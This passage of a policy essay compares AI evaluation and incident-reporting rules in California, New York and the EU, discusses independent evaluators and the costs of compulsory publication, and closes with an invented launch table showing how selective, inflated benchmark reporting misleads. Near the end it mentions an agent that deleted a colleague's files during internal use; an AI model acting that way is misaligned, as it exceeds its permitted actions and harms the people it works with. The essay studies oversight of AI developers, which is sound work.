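METR has no good reply to the point about power, because an evaluator that depends on an invitation can't compel anything. Publicity makes up for some of this, but only while people are paying attention. Anthropic has publicly promised access, so withdrawing it would look bad, as silence does in the unraveling argument.

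Using several evaluators would reduce the dependence on one organisation's friendships and funding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators and reports early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. More evaluators won't help much if all of them lack reliable tests. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

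Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questions the emphasis on auditing. An auditor checks a company's claims against a standard, but AI companies seldom make claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify, and nobody has settled how to measure the risk. Cotra therefore wants the evidence published, so that people can develop standards without relying on private judgement. Where the evidence can be published, the evaluator's independence also matters less, because readers can check the reasoning.

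### What the law requires in December 2026

California's act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026. A voluntary code of practice details how developers can comply with the European rules. The European safety duties reach smaller models than California's do. Chae and colleagues put the EU's threshold at 10^25 computing operations in training, a tenth of California's.

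| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents for the public | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | A safety framework, and reports on new models | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, only where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| Documents for officials | Regular summaries of risks from models in internal use | Incident reports | The full safety framework and model reports |
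| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty, including for false statements | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Must developers publish every result? | No | No | No |

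None of the three has been enforceable for a full year, so they offer little evidence about whether penalties change what companies report. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European penalty would be $600 million, while California's would be $1 million, or about half an hour of revenue.

California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This deters exaggeration. A company could also break the rule by leaving out so much that the rest became misleading, but someone would have to know about the missing results to bring a case. A launch announcement that shows six good coding and mathematics scores and leaves out nine worse ones isn't about catastrophic risk, so this rule doesn't cover it, though general consumer law might.

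The European penalties also cover incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. The Commission can therefore ask a developer for unpublished results, though the public may never see the answers. This is the closest any of these laws comes to the FDA's position.

Laws that tie reports to a model's release can also miss the period before it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. California addresses this by having companies send its Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, which cover only catastrophic risks from internal use. Those summaries might cover a model that a company never releases,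 such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

The incident deadlines would not have changed much in 2026. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic published its first three cases, well within 15 days of discovering them. Google's Gemini case and OpenAI's wiki episode took much longer to become public, but neither seems to meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt. The European code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cyberattacks, which might cover some of the break-ins. In both places, companies would report to the authorities, not to the public.

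A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also does nothing about incidents the company hasn't looked for, as with Anthropic's break-in from January. If reporting is embarrassing, the rule gives companies a small reason to search less. It would need to come with a duty to search test records for signs of trouble, as Anthropic did in July.

Some rules for outside testing already exist. As *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes, companies that sign the European code commit to using qualified independent evaluators, and SB 315 in Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the act, which includes following its own published safety framework, so the audit would cover less at a company that promised little. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes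 a voluntary White House accord that six American companies signed in September. Anthropic reports that the signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

### What compulsory publication would cost

Publishing every result in full would sometimes be dangerous. An attacker who read that a model failed at step four of making a pathogen but succeeded at the other steps could learn where to seek help. For such tests, a developer could publish the name of the test, its general subject and whether the model passed a threshold set beforehand, while an official or outside evaluator reads the rest. Readers would get less detail, but they would still learn of any bad result.

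Publishing a test in full can also ruin it for later use, since developers may train on the questions. But the scores can be public while the questions stay private, and a hash of the question set would let an evaluator confirm later that it hadn't changed.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with because the result itself may be the secret, as with Anthropic's figures on the speed of its research. Requiring every developer to publish the same kinds of figures would reduce each one's disadvantage, but developers in countries without the rule would still benefit.

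According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR has also considered that developers that have to disclose risks may try not to discover them. Suppose an optional safety test costs $100,000 and saves a company $150,000 on average by revealing faults that it can fix early. The company will run it. Now suppose the law requires the company to publish the result, the test has a 30% chance of a bad result, and a bad headline would cost $200,000 in lost sales. The expected loss from publicity is $60,000, which brings the test's total cost to $160,000. That is more than the $150,000 it saves, so the company no longer runs it. The public then knows less than before, and the faults stay in the model.

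There are two ways to weaken this incentive. The first is to let the company publish the bad result 90 days later, together with the fix. The headline might then cost only $100,000, so the expected cost would fall to $30,000 and the test would be worth running again. But customers would use the faulty model in the meantime. The second is to require every developer to run a core set of tests and apply lighter rules to the rest. PulseAugur also reports that METR suggested tiers of disclosure, in which some information goes only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

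A sensible rule would probably combine these. Developers would publish the scores from the core tests, list every other test by name, and show the sensitive results to someone independent. Exploratory tests that engineers run while building a model could be exempt unless the developer later advertises one of the scores. People would argue about which tests count as exploratory, because a developer could easily describe a disappointing test that way afterwards. Registration would help here too if developers had to label each test before running it.

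### A launch table rewritten

The developer in the invented case at the start published six gains averaging 8 points and left out nine other results. Suppose it also inflated two scores. Its programming score of 74 was the best of ten runs that averaged 71. On web research, it gave the new model a search tool that the old one didn't have, which raised the new model's score from 53 to 59. Under the rules, both models would have the same tools and every score would be an average of ten runs.

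| Test (higher is better) | Old model | New model in the launch table | New model under the rules | Change under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 62 | 74 | 71 | +9 |
| Mathematics | 71 | 80 | 80 | +9 |
| Science | 78 | 85 | 85 | +7 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 90 | 96 | 96 | +6 |
| Spreadsheets | 66 | 71 | 71 | +5 |
| Web research | 50 | 59 | 53 | +3 |
| Translation | 88 | Not shown | 88 | 0 |
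| General knowledge | 84 | Not shown | 84 | 0 |
| Long documents | 81 | Not shown | 81 | 0 |
| Following instructions | 76 | Not shown | 76 | 0 |
| Protecting privacy | 85 | Not shown | 82 | −3 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | 79 | Not shown | 75 | −4 |
| Medical questions | 73 | Not shown | 67 | −6 |
| Resisting planted instructions | 80 | Not shown | 73 | −7 |
| Admitting when it doesn't know | 70 | Not shown | 60 | −10 |

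Correcting the programming score lowers the average gain on the six advertised tests from 8 points to 7.5, and giving both models the same tools lowers it to 6.5. Including the other nine tests lowers the average gain to 0.6. An outsider who re-ran only the advertised tests would have found the first two problems but not the larger effect of leaving out nine tests.

The rule on safeguards requires the developer to test the new model with its safeguards off, which it had never done. The model refuses 96% of dangerous requests with safeguards on, but without them it correctly answers 55% of chemistry questions relevant to weapons, compared with 40% for the old model. The developer should report this result beside the refusal score and leave it out of the average, because greater knowledge of chemistry is useful to most customers but worrying to a regulator.

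Two notes would go under the table. The first is the redaction statement: "We have withheld one biology result for security reasons. An outside evaluator has read it and does not think it changes our conclusions." The second records that an agent deleted a colleague's files during internal use, and that the developer reported this nine days after discovering it.

The new model is still better for some people, such as programmers, who get a 9-point improvement and may not care about the other results. But a hospital choosing a model to answer patients' questions would want to know that the new one does worse on medical questions and is less likely to admit when it doesn't know. The launch table left out both results.
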